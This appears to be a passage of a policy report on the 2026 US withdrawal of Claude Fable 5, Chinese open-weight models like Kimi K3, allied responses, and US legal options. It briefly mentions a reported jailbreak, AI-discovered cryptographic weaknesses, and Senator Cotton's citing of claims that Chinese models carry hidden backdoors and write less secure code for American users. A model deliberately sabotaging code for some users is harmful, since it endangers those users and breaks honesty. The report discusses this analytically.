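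The window formula gives rough odds. If another laboratory takes one year on average to find the same weaknesses, an organisation that takes six months on average to repair its systems finishes first 67% of the time. An organisation that takes three years finishes first 25% of the time, even if Anthropic and OpenAI never publish anything. A 30-day hold on the models would make almost no difference to that slower organisation.

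The inference could be wrong in either direction. Published lags come from tests of hacking and general ability, and finding a new weakness in cryptography may take research skills that develop on a different schedule. It may also take a lot of computing power, which Chinese laboratories lack. But two companies made such discoveries separately within a few months, so a third could probably do it too. The joint statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs."

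Withholding harms defenders less here than it does with software flaws. A company can't fix a bug in its program until it knows where the bug is, but it can install post-quantum algorithms without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. But secrecy makes it harder to decide what to replace first. Hurst reports that the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda read the NSA's advice as a sign that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA already preferred other algorithms in its earlier guidance. He thinks organisations should move to the new algorithms faster either way. That is sensible, but an organisation that can replace only a tenth of its equipment next year would gain from knowing which equipment is at risk.

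The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of decrypting it later. New algorithms can't protect messages that someone has already copied, so each month in which nobody else finds the weaknesses helps keep those messages secret longer.

Anthropic has handled other such discoveries differently. In July it published two attacks that researchers had found using Mythos Preview, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and one on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), so publishing them let cryptographers learn from the results without giving attackers anything to exploit. In response to the December findings, the two companies are also adding safeguards to their commercial models to stop customers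 from using them to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards would not hold for an equally capable open-weight model.

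## What customers and allied countries do when access is uncertain

AI buyers compare models on capability, price and the risk of losing access. The June directive made that risk much harder to ignore. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that companies' continuity plans had not covered this kind of withdrawal, because a supplier can't fix an outage that the law requires. Customers who bought Fable 5 through large cloud platforms lost it too, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

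A downloaded model removes the risk of losing access. Three months before the directive, Grogan (2026) argued in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding a model's weights no longer depends on the developer's policies or finances. Open models trail closed ones by roughly two to seven months, so most buyers would have to give up some capability for this security. Grogan thought open models had already caught up, which would remove the tradeoff.

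### What a fallback costs

Running a very large open-weight model takes expensive hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip. The 64 chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would therefore cost about $1.9 million to $3.2 million. At $40,000 a chip, that is $640,000 a year over four years, before electricity and staff.

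Suppose a company relies on a hosted American model and loses L dollars for each day without it. If the chance of an 18-day withdrawal in any year is p, the expected annual loss is 18 × p × L. The company's own copy of K3 pays for itself if that loss exceeds $640,000.

| Chance of an 18-day withdrawal in a year | Daily loss at which the fallback pays for itself |
|---|---|
| 100% | $36,000 |
| 50% | $71,000 |
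| 25% | $142,000 |
| 10% | $356,000 |

Most companies would lose less than this. A firm with 50 programmers who each cost $1,000 a day would lose $50,000 a day if they all stopped work, but in June they could have carried on with Anthropic's older models or GPT-5.5. The firm would then lose only the difference between the missing model and the next best one. A second American supplier is a much cheaper fallback than 64 chips, though it fails if the government restricts several companies at once. The firm could also store the weights and rent machines when it needs them.

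Delaying a new model's release costs a buyer even less. If the model would save the firm $2,000 a day, a 30-day delay costs it $60,000, less than a tenth of the cost of a year's hardware. Sudden withdrawals are therefore a much better reason to switch than delayed releases. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require published criteria for restricting a model, a notice period, and an automatic end to emergency orders after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. Those rules would help buyers plan even if the government restricted models just as often.

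Many buyers would choose an open-weight model even if they were sure of access to US models, because it is cheap. Commey cites British estimates that a long hacking run costs about 70 times as much with Claude Opus as with DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company that finds V4 Pro good enough for its work therefore has a good reason to use it. This makes it hard to tell from adoption figures how many users are worried about access.

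### Who uses Chinese open-weight models

The most careful measurement covers scientists. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text papers for the names of language models. Software then classified whether each ambiguous name, such as "Gemini" or "Falcon", referred to the model, and whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it. The classifications of use were right about 89% of the time, measured against labels produced mostly by an AI model. Dunivin also filtered out disclosures that AI had helped write the paper. After these steps, 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 remained.

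About 40% of these papers used a single model family, and they are the most informative because the researchers had to choose one. In the first half of 2026, 44.0% of these single-family papers used an open-weight family, and Alibaba's Qwen alone accounted for 22.0%. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%. Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices, or about 27% of all single-family papers.

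Much of this use is in China itself. Dunivin adjusted for publication date and research field and found that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China, up from 0.3% in 2023. But researchers in the latter group still chose other open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, twice as often as Chinese ones.

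The 9.2% is probably too low. Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen, compared with 82.1% of papers from all years that used closed models, so the adjusted comparison leaves out many Qwen users. The study shows that the move towards Chinese models began well before the release controls, but it can't show any reaction to the Fable 5 shutdown, because its data end in June 2026 and papers take months to write and publish.

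Downloads suggest wider use of Chinese models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* reports that Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2026, and that more than 200,000 models have been adapted from Qwen. It adds that downloads alone do not show that a model is built into products, earns revenue or is used inside companies.

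Figures on start-ups' use of open models tend to come from people with an interest in the result. In July, the Little Tech Association wrote to the US government on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, urging it to preserve access to these models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the letter cites a survey of founders backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, which is a member of the association. Nearly half of the companies that replied ran most of their production work on open-weight models. Y Combinator benefits if its start-ups can use cheap models, and founders who use them may have been more likely to reply. The survey also covered open-weight models from every country, so it doesn't show how many start-ups use Chinese ones. Most of the companies ran the models on their own hardware or with American hosting firms.

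According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), Moonshot's revenue from its own hosted service has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3. Customers of that service don't hold the weights, so Moonshot or the Chinese government could cut them off. Quality and price therefore probably attracted them more than secure access did.

### Anthropic's revenue before and after June

If American companies are losing much business because access is unreliable, the loss should appear first in Anthropic's revenue. The company had revenue of $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and expected $10.9 billion in the second, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). That implies second-quarter revenue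 of about $11.6 billion, more than Anthropic had forecast, even though Fable 5 was off the market for the last 18 days of the quarter.

This is a weak test of how much harm a shutdown can do. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Anthropic switched it off, so most customers can't have built much around it. But some businesses had already put the new models into their daily operations, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that their work stopped mid-task. Withdrawing a model that customers had used for a year would do far more damage.

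Lost trust would take longer to show than lost sales. Anthropic's growth slowed from about $6.8 billion of extra revenue in the second quarter to $5.2 billion in the third. That might reflect customers leaving, but GPT-5.6 also went on general sale in July, and no company can keep more than doubling its revenue every quarter. Anthropic kept growing into the autumn. Its run rate (current revenue scaled up to a full year) had passed $47 billion in May, according to a company statement quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By 31 October it was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). In the filing that gave this figure, Anthropic warned that growth might slow sharply, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026).

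These figures show no effect from the shutdown, but they are company-wide totals, so they can't rule out a modest one. European customers could have left while American ones spent more, and large customers may be waiting for contracts to end. The figures do show that businesses will pay tens of billions of dollars a year for closed models even when cheaper open-weight models a few months behind are available. A commentary published by CEPA, a Washington think tank, claims that European and Asian customers now look to less erratic suppliers. If so, too few have left to stop Anthropic's revenue from growing by nearly half in a quarter.

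The shutdown may have mattered more to investors. Semafor wrote that it is hard to take a company worth nearly $1 trillion public while one of its main products is off the market. Forecasts from the firm FutureSearch suggest that the main effect was a higher risk of a long delay to Anthropic's stock market listing. The firm moved its median listing date only from 20 to 15 December, but it cut the chance of a listing before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%.

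### How allied governments reacted

Before the directive, Anthropic had given Mythos to organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers, so that they could scan their systems for vulnerabilities. The count comes from a company statement reported in The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. The directive took away a means of defence from these allies as well as a commercial product, and the partial exemption of 26 June covered only American organisations.

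G7 leaders met in France three days after the directive. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Newsday (2026) reported that President Emmanuel Macron welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but criticised its reaction as "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI. He also said that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was milder, praising American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and saying both sides would gain if the EU used the best models.

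The leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, but by October the EU still had no guarantee. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, describes how Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to sign the declaration of Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains. Viola's main request was assured access to American chips and models. He did not get it, but the EU still joined within weeks of the shutdown. It has since been looking to band together with Canada to bargain with Washington and explore alternatives to American AI.

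Europe wanted its own AI industry before the directive, and the Commission had already presented plans that month to build up European AI and computing. The shutdown gave supporters of those plans a vivid example, and France's advisory council on AI and digital affairs called it an alarm signal, according to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026). Macron was still urging Europe in December to invest faster to keep up with the US and China, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

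The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that countries afraid of losing access will probably turn to Chinese AI. Europe has so far moved towards domestic suppliers and Canada, and Reiners notes the EU has also become more wary of Chinese technology. Even so, he thinks Chinese open-weight models may prove irresistible because they are cheap and offer independence.

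Reiners considers the fear of an American "kill switch" overblown. He thinks the administration reacted hastily to a reported jailbreak with the only tool it had, and that it could coerce allies without hurting America's most profitable companies. He may well be right about American intentions, but a water company that loses its security tool is in the same position whether or not Washington meant harm.

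Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The US kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Europeans still use GPS alongside Galileo, which suggests that allies who doubt their access to American AI will pay for an alternative and keep buying American AI too.

### Open weights as a hedge

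Few countries could build a frontier model. The US and China have about 90% of the computing power used for such models, and Woodward and Rogoyski expect a single large training run to cost over $1 billion by 2027. Running someone else's model costs much less. They estimate that a country would spend tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars equipping itself to run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. One of them could run about 1,500 copies of Kimi K3 at once, at 64 chips per copy.

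They advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, and to keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Organisations should store its weights locally and regularly practise switching to it. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House told American national security agencies to do something similar by adapting models from diverse suppliers. Woodward and Rogoyski think an older model is good enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and reviewing code. It would help less against attackers using newer models.

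Foreign governments can also restrict access to the fallback. In July, the US was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A country that uses Claude and also rents access to Kimi K3 from an American hosting company could then lose both through decisions made in Washington. China could also withhold its next models. Anyone who had stored a model's weights would still have them after either decision, but would need chips to run them, and those are mostly American. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70% had a foreign partner, usually an American one.

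Sharma writes that in 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign AI" system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Moonshot also keeps some control over K3, because its licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement.

Britain can reduce the technical part of this risk but not the political part. It has respected model testers and a public supercomputer, Isambard-AI, but a single frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much power. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because British hardware cannot guarantee access to the next American model. They recommend that dependent countries negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. They concede that June 2026 is a single case that may have been an aberration,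 but they expect governments to reuse a power that has worked once.

Stored weights also go out of date. Sharma argues that countries come to depend on a supplier's next release more than on the model they already have. She calls the current dependence on Chinese models "shallow" because a ministry could retrain its system on an American model within months. Developers in Southeast Asia deliberately build their own models on a mix of American and Chinese ones. Switching will become harder if their engineers, software and adapted models come to rely on one Chinese model family.

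## What US law can do about weights published in China

The US government was able to take Claude Fable 5 off the market with its June directive because Anthropic is an American company and ran the model on its own machines. Moonshot is Chinese, and other companies can run its Kimi K3 model without its help. US law can still make it costly or illegal for American companies to use or host a Chinese model. But it can do very little about hackers in other countries who have downloaded one, and fear of hackers was the main reason for the release controls.

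### Why export rules miss the file

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. US controls govern what leaves the United States and what people abroad later do with items of American origin. But an American who downloads Kimi K3, a Chinese model, is importing it, and a Brazilian who downloads it from a Chinese server may have no contact with the United States.

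The Commerce Department's export rules also largely exclude software and technology that anyone can obtain and share freely, so even an American developer's weights mostly fall outside the rules once they are public.

The Biden administration kept this exclusion in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licences for exporting advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. Developers who published their weights openly did not need a licence to export them. The government never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

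Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only "at the right chokepoints". Hugging Face seems like one because it is an American company and stores most of the popular models' weights. The government could try to make it remove Kimi K3, but Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, and people who already have the weights could share them. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, thought downloads could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

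The government has other measures, most of which act on American users and suppliers.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it stops | What it leaves | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone supplying American items to the listed developer | Unlicensed supply of those items | Downloading and running published weights | Threatened over distillation, not used by mid-October |
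| Supply-chain rules | People and companies under US jurisdiction | Business use of named foreign models | Use abroad, and private copies | Drafted in 2025, then dropped |
| Procurement bans | Federal agencies and their contractors | Government use, and sometimes products built on the models | The rest of the economy | Pentagon bars DeepSeek; Congress considering more |
| Duties on hosts | American cloud companies | Easy access to very large models | Foreign hosts, private machines, small models | Considered in 2025, then dropped |
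| Action against distillation | Developers accused of copying | Some future copying | Models already published | Threatened |
| Chip rules | Chip exporters and overseas data centres | Some training of future models | Models already published | Tightened in November |

### Listing a developer

The Entity List names foreign organisations that nobody may supply with specified American goods, software or technology without a licence. Listing a Chinese laboratory such as Moonshot would restrict what Americans send to it, but would not directly stop them from downloading its weights. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories in 2025. Its statement that this would "effectively cut off U.S. access" overstates the direct legal effect. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese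 AI Models* calls the plan a "puzzling idea of imposing export controls on imports".

Z.ai's history supports the narrower reading. The Commerce Department put the company, then called Zhipu AI, on the list in January 2025. Z.ai still released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and the next month Hugging Face, an American company, ran the model on its own machines to investigate the break-in.

A listing could still deter businesses. Moonshot requires large hosting companies to negotiate an agreement with it. An American host that helped Moonshot's engineers fix a problem might be exporting technology to a listed company, and many corporate lawyers would advise against the risk. One of Axios' sources described the government's approach as "slower and more durable" than a ban, combining the threat of listings with procurement rules and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models.

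Treasury sanctions go further, since they can forbid Americans to do any business with a company. They usually rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which gives the president powers over foreign commerce in a declared national emergency. But IEEPA does not let the president regulate imports of "information or informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied on that exception when they blocked restrictions on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. A court would have to decide whether a file of weights counts as informational material. Sanctions would also do more to stop payments for Moonshot's hosted service than free downloads.

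### Supply chains and government contracts

Supply-chain rules fit the problem better because they govern technology coming into the country. A 2019 executive order lets the Commerce Department prohibit dealings in information technology supplied by companies under a foreign adversary's control. Axios reported that in the summer of 2025 the department circulated draft rules that would have used such powers against Chinese open models.

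The department used this power in 2024 to ban sales of the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software. The ban also cut off updates, and antivirus software soon becomes useless without them, whereas downloaded model weights keep working. A bank would probably obey a ban on Qwen, but a three-person start-up running the model on its own machine could ignore the ban with little chance of being caught.

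Procurement bans are easier to enforce, because the government decides what it buys and can write conditions into contracts. Senator Tom Cotton (2026), chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 29 July that the Defense Department already barred its agencies and contractors from using DeepSeek. He wanted to extend the ban to other Chinese models and to contractors across the government.

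Cotton's best example was Cursor, an American company whose coding agent is based on Kimi. Defence contractors use Cursor's tools to write software for the Pentagon. He worried about hidden backdoors, which audits may miss, and cited research finding that Chinese models write less secure code when the user is American. He also cited an estimate that nearly 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the Y Combinator survey, in which only about half the companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models from any country.

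Two proposals before Congress would go further, as Zhou describes them:

- The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern". It would also bar software that relies on those models, so an American company could lose government customers because of the model underneath its product. There are limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.
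- Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon prohibit models from ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. It would also cover "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a restricted model through further training, distillation, compression or merging.

Both were still proposals in mid-October. The derivative clause closes a loophole, because otherwise a contractor could retrain Qwen slightly and rename it. But it might also cover American models. Olmo 3's developers trained it partly on Qwen's answers, so a contractor using Olmo would need to know whether that made it "substantially" derived from Qwen. Many developers don't publish their training data, so a contractor often couldn't find out whether a model was trained on Qwen's answers.

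### Hosting Kimi K3

Most customers can't run the largest Chinese models themselves, so the US might be able to control access through the companies that host them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. The Chinese technology site ifanr reports that the download is about 1.56 terabytes and that Moonshot recommends running the model on 64 or more AI chips.

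The model consists mainly of 896 "experts", blocks of weights that specialise during training. It uses only 16 of them, plus some shared parts, for each word fragment it processes, so only about 104 billion parameters are active and each answer takes much less computation. But the next fragment may need different experts, so the machines running the model have to keep all 896 quickly accessible. Ifanr calculated that just holding the weights would take at least 25 Mac minis with 64 gigabytes of memory each. Even then, the connections between them would be too slow for practical use.

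The model can run on far fewer than the recommended 64 chips. The Kimi K3 deployment page of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, recommends two machines with Nvidia H200 chips. Each machine normally has eight chips with 141 gigabytes of memory apiece, so the two together have 16 chips and about 2.3 terabytes. AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in AI chips, gives a configuration with eight of its own chips. At Woodward and Rogoyski's figure of $30,000 to $50,000 a chip, the hardware would cost as follows.

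| Set-up | Chips | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's recommendation | 64 | $1.9 million to $3.2 million |
| Two H200 machines | 16 | $480,000 to $800,000 |
| AMD's configuration | 8 | $240,000 to $400,000 |

The smaller set-ups would serve fewer users at once. They are still too expensive for most small businesses and amateur hackers, but a criminal gang with a few hundred thousand dollars could afford one. A private copy kept as an emergency fallback would also cost between an eighth and a quarter of what the 64-chip recommendation implies.

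Renting is much easier. Fireworks, Together AI, Baseten, DigitalOcean and Nebius were ready to host K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, according to Zhang Fengjing's *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (2026). The first four are American, so Washington could regulate them. In 2025 the White House considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Since nobody can fully audit weights for backdoors, no careful company could give that guarantee, and the order would have worked much like a ban.

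Such an order would have two large gaps. First, customers could turn to hosts outside American control, since Nebius is Dutch and Huawei announced on the same day that its own chips supported K3. Second, a customer inside the United States could rent bare machines and load the weights privately. Unlike a company that sells answers from K3, the company renting out the machines may not know which model is running on them. To close this second gap, the government would have to make cloud companies inspect what their customers run, which would be much more intrusive than regulating which models those companies offer.

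Smaller models avoid the problem because people can run them without a host. When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it also released reduced versions with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, and a single Mac mini can run those with 7 or 14 billion. Most people who said they were running R1 at home were using one of these reduced versions. Moonshot did not release a small version of K3, but anyone with the weights can use K3 to train one, though it would be weaker.

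Duties on hosts would therefore mainly hinder people who lack the money or skill to run a very large model themselves. In Commey's calculations, misuse by unskilled attackers is the factor that most favours control, which is an argument for regulating hosts. But those attackers could instead use Moonshot's own service or a host in another country.

### Action against distillation

After K3's release, officials focused on how Moonshot had made the model. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation but condemned "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the distinction might let the government act against particular Chinese companies without restricting open weights in general. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that in such cases "sanctions and Entity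 List designations will be on the table".

Those penalties would apply only to developers that copied. They might deter some future copying, but K3 would remain available. The government would also need evidence of copying for a particular model. Moonshot denies distilling K3 from other models, and Lambert thinks Fable 5 was on sale too briefly to have mattered.

Just Security objects to using national security powers to protect one company's intellectual property. It suggests that companies take complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents, copyrights or trade secrets. This would put the evidence before a neutral body, but it probably wouldn't work against a download. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the commission's power over imported "articles" covers physical objects and not data sent electronically.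 A company could instead sue in an ordinary court, but enforcing a judgment against a developer in China would still be a problem.

American developers can also make distillation harder themselves, as Anthropic did in October. According to Zhou, David Sacks suggested that such defences might reduce the need for government action. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had said in July that distillation was "definitely a technical issue".

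### The chip rule of November

The main legal change since October is a BIS rule, in effect since 19 November, on the chips that Chinese developers rent. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that they know will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or a Chinese parent. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence to continue serving them. Officials will decide applications case by case.

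The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Chips for companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have major effects on a broad set of industries (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

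This rule has a firmer legal basis than the June directive to Anthropic. The new licence requirement applies to chips that have physically crossed a border, so it depends much less on whether remote access counts as an export.

Restricting Chinese companies' access to rented computing power applies before a model exists, when export controls have the most effect on open weights. If those companies lose that access, their next models may take longer to match American ones. The effect depends on how many licences BIS grants and how well it detects evasion. A large sale of Nvidia chips directly to China could cancel it out.

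### The argument of July 2026

Officials had considered most of these measures in 2025, a year before K3. Axios reported that they discussed Entity List designations, supply-chain rules, liability for hosts, and a warning from the NSA and the White House cyber office about Chinese laboratories. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Some of those opponents, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left. Supporters of restrictions tried again when K3 appeared, because it was cheap and nearly as capable as the best American models.

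Sacks blamed the American laboratories, writing on 19 July that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months those laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models. Brockman said he had taken no part in any such conversation about Chinese models.

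Two groups of companies then wrote public letters, which Just Security's account conflates. The start-ups' Little Tech Association asked for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide", according to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* adds that the start-ups wanted targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban.

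Larger companies joined in with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, strengthen competition and let customers control their own data. They conceded that nobody can recall published weights, but said defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They asked for computing power for start-ups and researchers, and opposed "premature restrictions" on open models.

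The letter never mentions China, so a government could accept all of it and still ban Qwen, provided that American open-weight models stayed legal. That may help explain why so many companies signed. The first 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and IBM, according to Nvidia's copy. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined within days. Zhang Fengjing counted 133 signatories by 28 July, and the total later passed 250, including Amazon. Many signatories had a commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips to anyone running a model, and all five companies that were ready to host K3 on its first day signed.

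Anthropic did not sign. In a statement of 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not address either of his main fears:

- An authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military dominance or repression. It could do that with a secret model, so it makes no difference whether American companies use the published ones.
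- Criminals or terrorists might use a model for cyberattacks or biological attacks. They are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban on business use would not stop them.

Amodei wanted stricter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that in biology an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

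Just Security read the statement less charitably, as an indirect way to get rid of Anthropic's main open competitors, because a crackdown on distillation could lead to bans on Chinese models. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, but Amodei's argument about criminals holds whatever his motive. A ban could protect American developers from Chinese competition at home without keeping a capability from attackers. If the government imposed one because release controls had hurt American companies, it would help those companies without restoring the safety gain lost to Chinese substitutes.

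Just Security also favours testing and would require any model to pass before it could be sold in the United States. American testers had already examined K3, so testing Chinese models is feasible. If a model failed, the government could keep it off American hosting services, but people could still download it.

The July push ended without a ban. On 4 August the administration presented a voluntary testing framework for closed models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). The executive order behind the framework could also have covered American open-weight models, but the final version leaves them out, and under its text nothing in the framework restricts open models after release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that officials were still negotiating separately over access to Chinese models and government purchases of them.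 Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the administration feared a few closed American companies dominating AI more than it feared Chinese competition.

Officials had therefore postponed the question of Chinese models. Zhou found that by mid-October they had still not added a Chinese developer to the Entity List over distillation.

### Whether weights are speech

A law against publishing or downloading weights could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) writes that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but he thinks any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway.

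The nearest precedents concern computer code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs online despite the export rules, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Weights are a harder case because a training process produces them and nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. But researchers study and modify weights, and publishing them is one way to share results. Even if a court treated weights as speech, the government could argue that it was regulating what they do when someone runs them.

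Moonshot is a foreign company operating abroad, so it probably can't claim First Amendment rights, but its American users might be able to. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. If weights are speech, someone who wanted to download K3 could make a similar argument. In January 2025, however, the Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, accepting the government's concern about the data the app collected on Americans. Courts would probably be more likely to uphold a restriction based on evidence of backdoors than one meant to protect American companies from cheaper competitors.

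Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone speaks. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide within a short, fixed time and then either grant a licence or go to court and justify the ban. A licensing system for weights that followed *Freedman* would need a firm deadline and quick review by a judge. The June directive had no deadline, but it restricted a hosted service, so it did not test whether the government may stop someone from publishing weights.

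Procurement bans raise the fewest constitutional problems, because the government can generally choose its own software. A ban on private downloads would raise the most and be the hardest to enforce.

### American open weights as an alternative

The US government could also try to make Chinese models less attractive by encouraging better American ones. Cotton and the signatories of the July letter both support this, though they disagree about restrictions. In early October the American start-up Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Nvidia had already invested about $800 million in the company and was discussing closer involvement, according to Zhou. Beam has less than a fifth of K3's parameters, so companies could run it on much less hardware. Amazon followed with Ergo in December.

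The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) argues that developers often choose Chinese models because American companies publish weights irregularly, which makes their releases hard to plan around. It proposes a trade based on a safe harbour, a legal provision that protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions.

The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law so they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Under the proposal, any laboratory that used this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent testers had checked each one for dangerous abilities. Competing hosts would push the price of using these models down towards the cost of computing, as they already do with Chinese models.

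The trade would bind only laboratories that wanted the protection, and its success would depend on how soon they had to publish their weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed model when Moonshot published it. If an American laboratory published each model's weights six months after putting the model on sale, customers who wanted the best open-weight model would probably still choose the Chinese one. To compete on ability, the laboratory would have to publish within two or three months. But, as Dean Ball explained in June, it recovers much of the training cost in those months. A laboratory might give up that income for a small model but not for its best one.

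The risk tests could cause delays too. If a model had strong hacking abilities, testers would have good reason to hold its weights back. A Chinese developer outside the scheme could publish a similar model in the meantime.

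## China's own controls on exporting model weights

Chinese developers can publish weights only because their government lets them. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from releasing weights by legal or other means. Webster infers that officials did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In October 2026, China's government proposed export rules covering the country's largest and strongest models. The draft leaves publication almost unrestricted, but it would give officials a legal way to restrict it later.

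### Rules at home

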